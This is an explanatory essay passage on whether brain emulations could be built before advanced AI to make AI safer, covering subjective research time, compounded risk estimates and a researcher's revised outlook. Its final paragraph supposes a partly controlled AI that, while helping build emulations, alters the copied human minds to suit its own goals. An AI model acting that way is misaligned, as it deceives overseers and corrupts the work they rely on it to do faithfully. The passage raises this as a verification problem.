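### What faster AI has changed

Salamon's case for building emulations first depends on how much subjective time they would have to design a safe AI. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran at 1,000 times natural speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years. But if they ran at the Digital Brain's measured speed, 1/65 of natural speed, they would have about three weeks.

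She also accepts that emulation wouldn't be a stable stopping point, because emulated researchers could go on to design more powerful AI. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one. If emulation brings a probability *e* of catastrophe and the later AI brings *a*, the total is

1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose that building AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk and that developing emulation carries an 8 per cent risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 13 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, but emulations would have to make AI considerably safer to justify developing them first.

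Rapid progress in AI has made it less likely that anyone will have this choice. Schons began studying emulation mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, hoping that systems whose thought and behaviour came from human brains would share human values. In his essay for Asimov Press, he says he is now less certain of this, "given the velocity of AI development". He has become more optimistic about emulation's progress. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, and he now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million. But he still expects a human emulation to take decades, and values emulation mainly as a tool for science.

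Emulation would be the safer route now only if governments held back other AI for decades, or if emulation arrived much sooner than Sandberg's model suggests. Salamon mentions another possibility, in which a partly controlled AI helps to build emulations, which then design a better AI. People would have to check that the first AI had copied a human mind correctly and hadn't changed it to suit its own goals. If they could do that reliably, they would already have solved part of the problem they wanted the emulations to solve.
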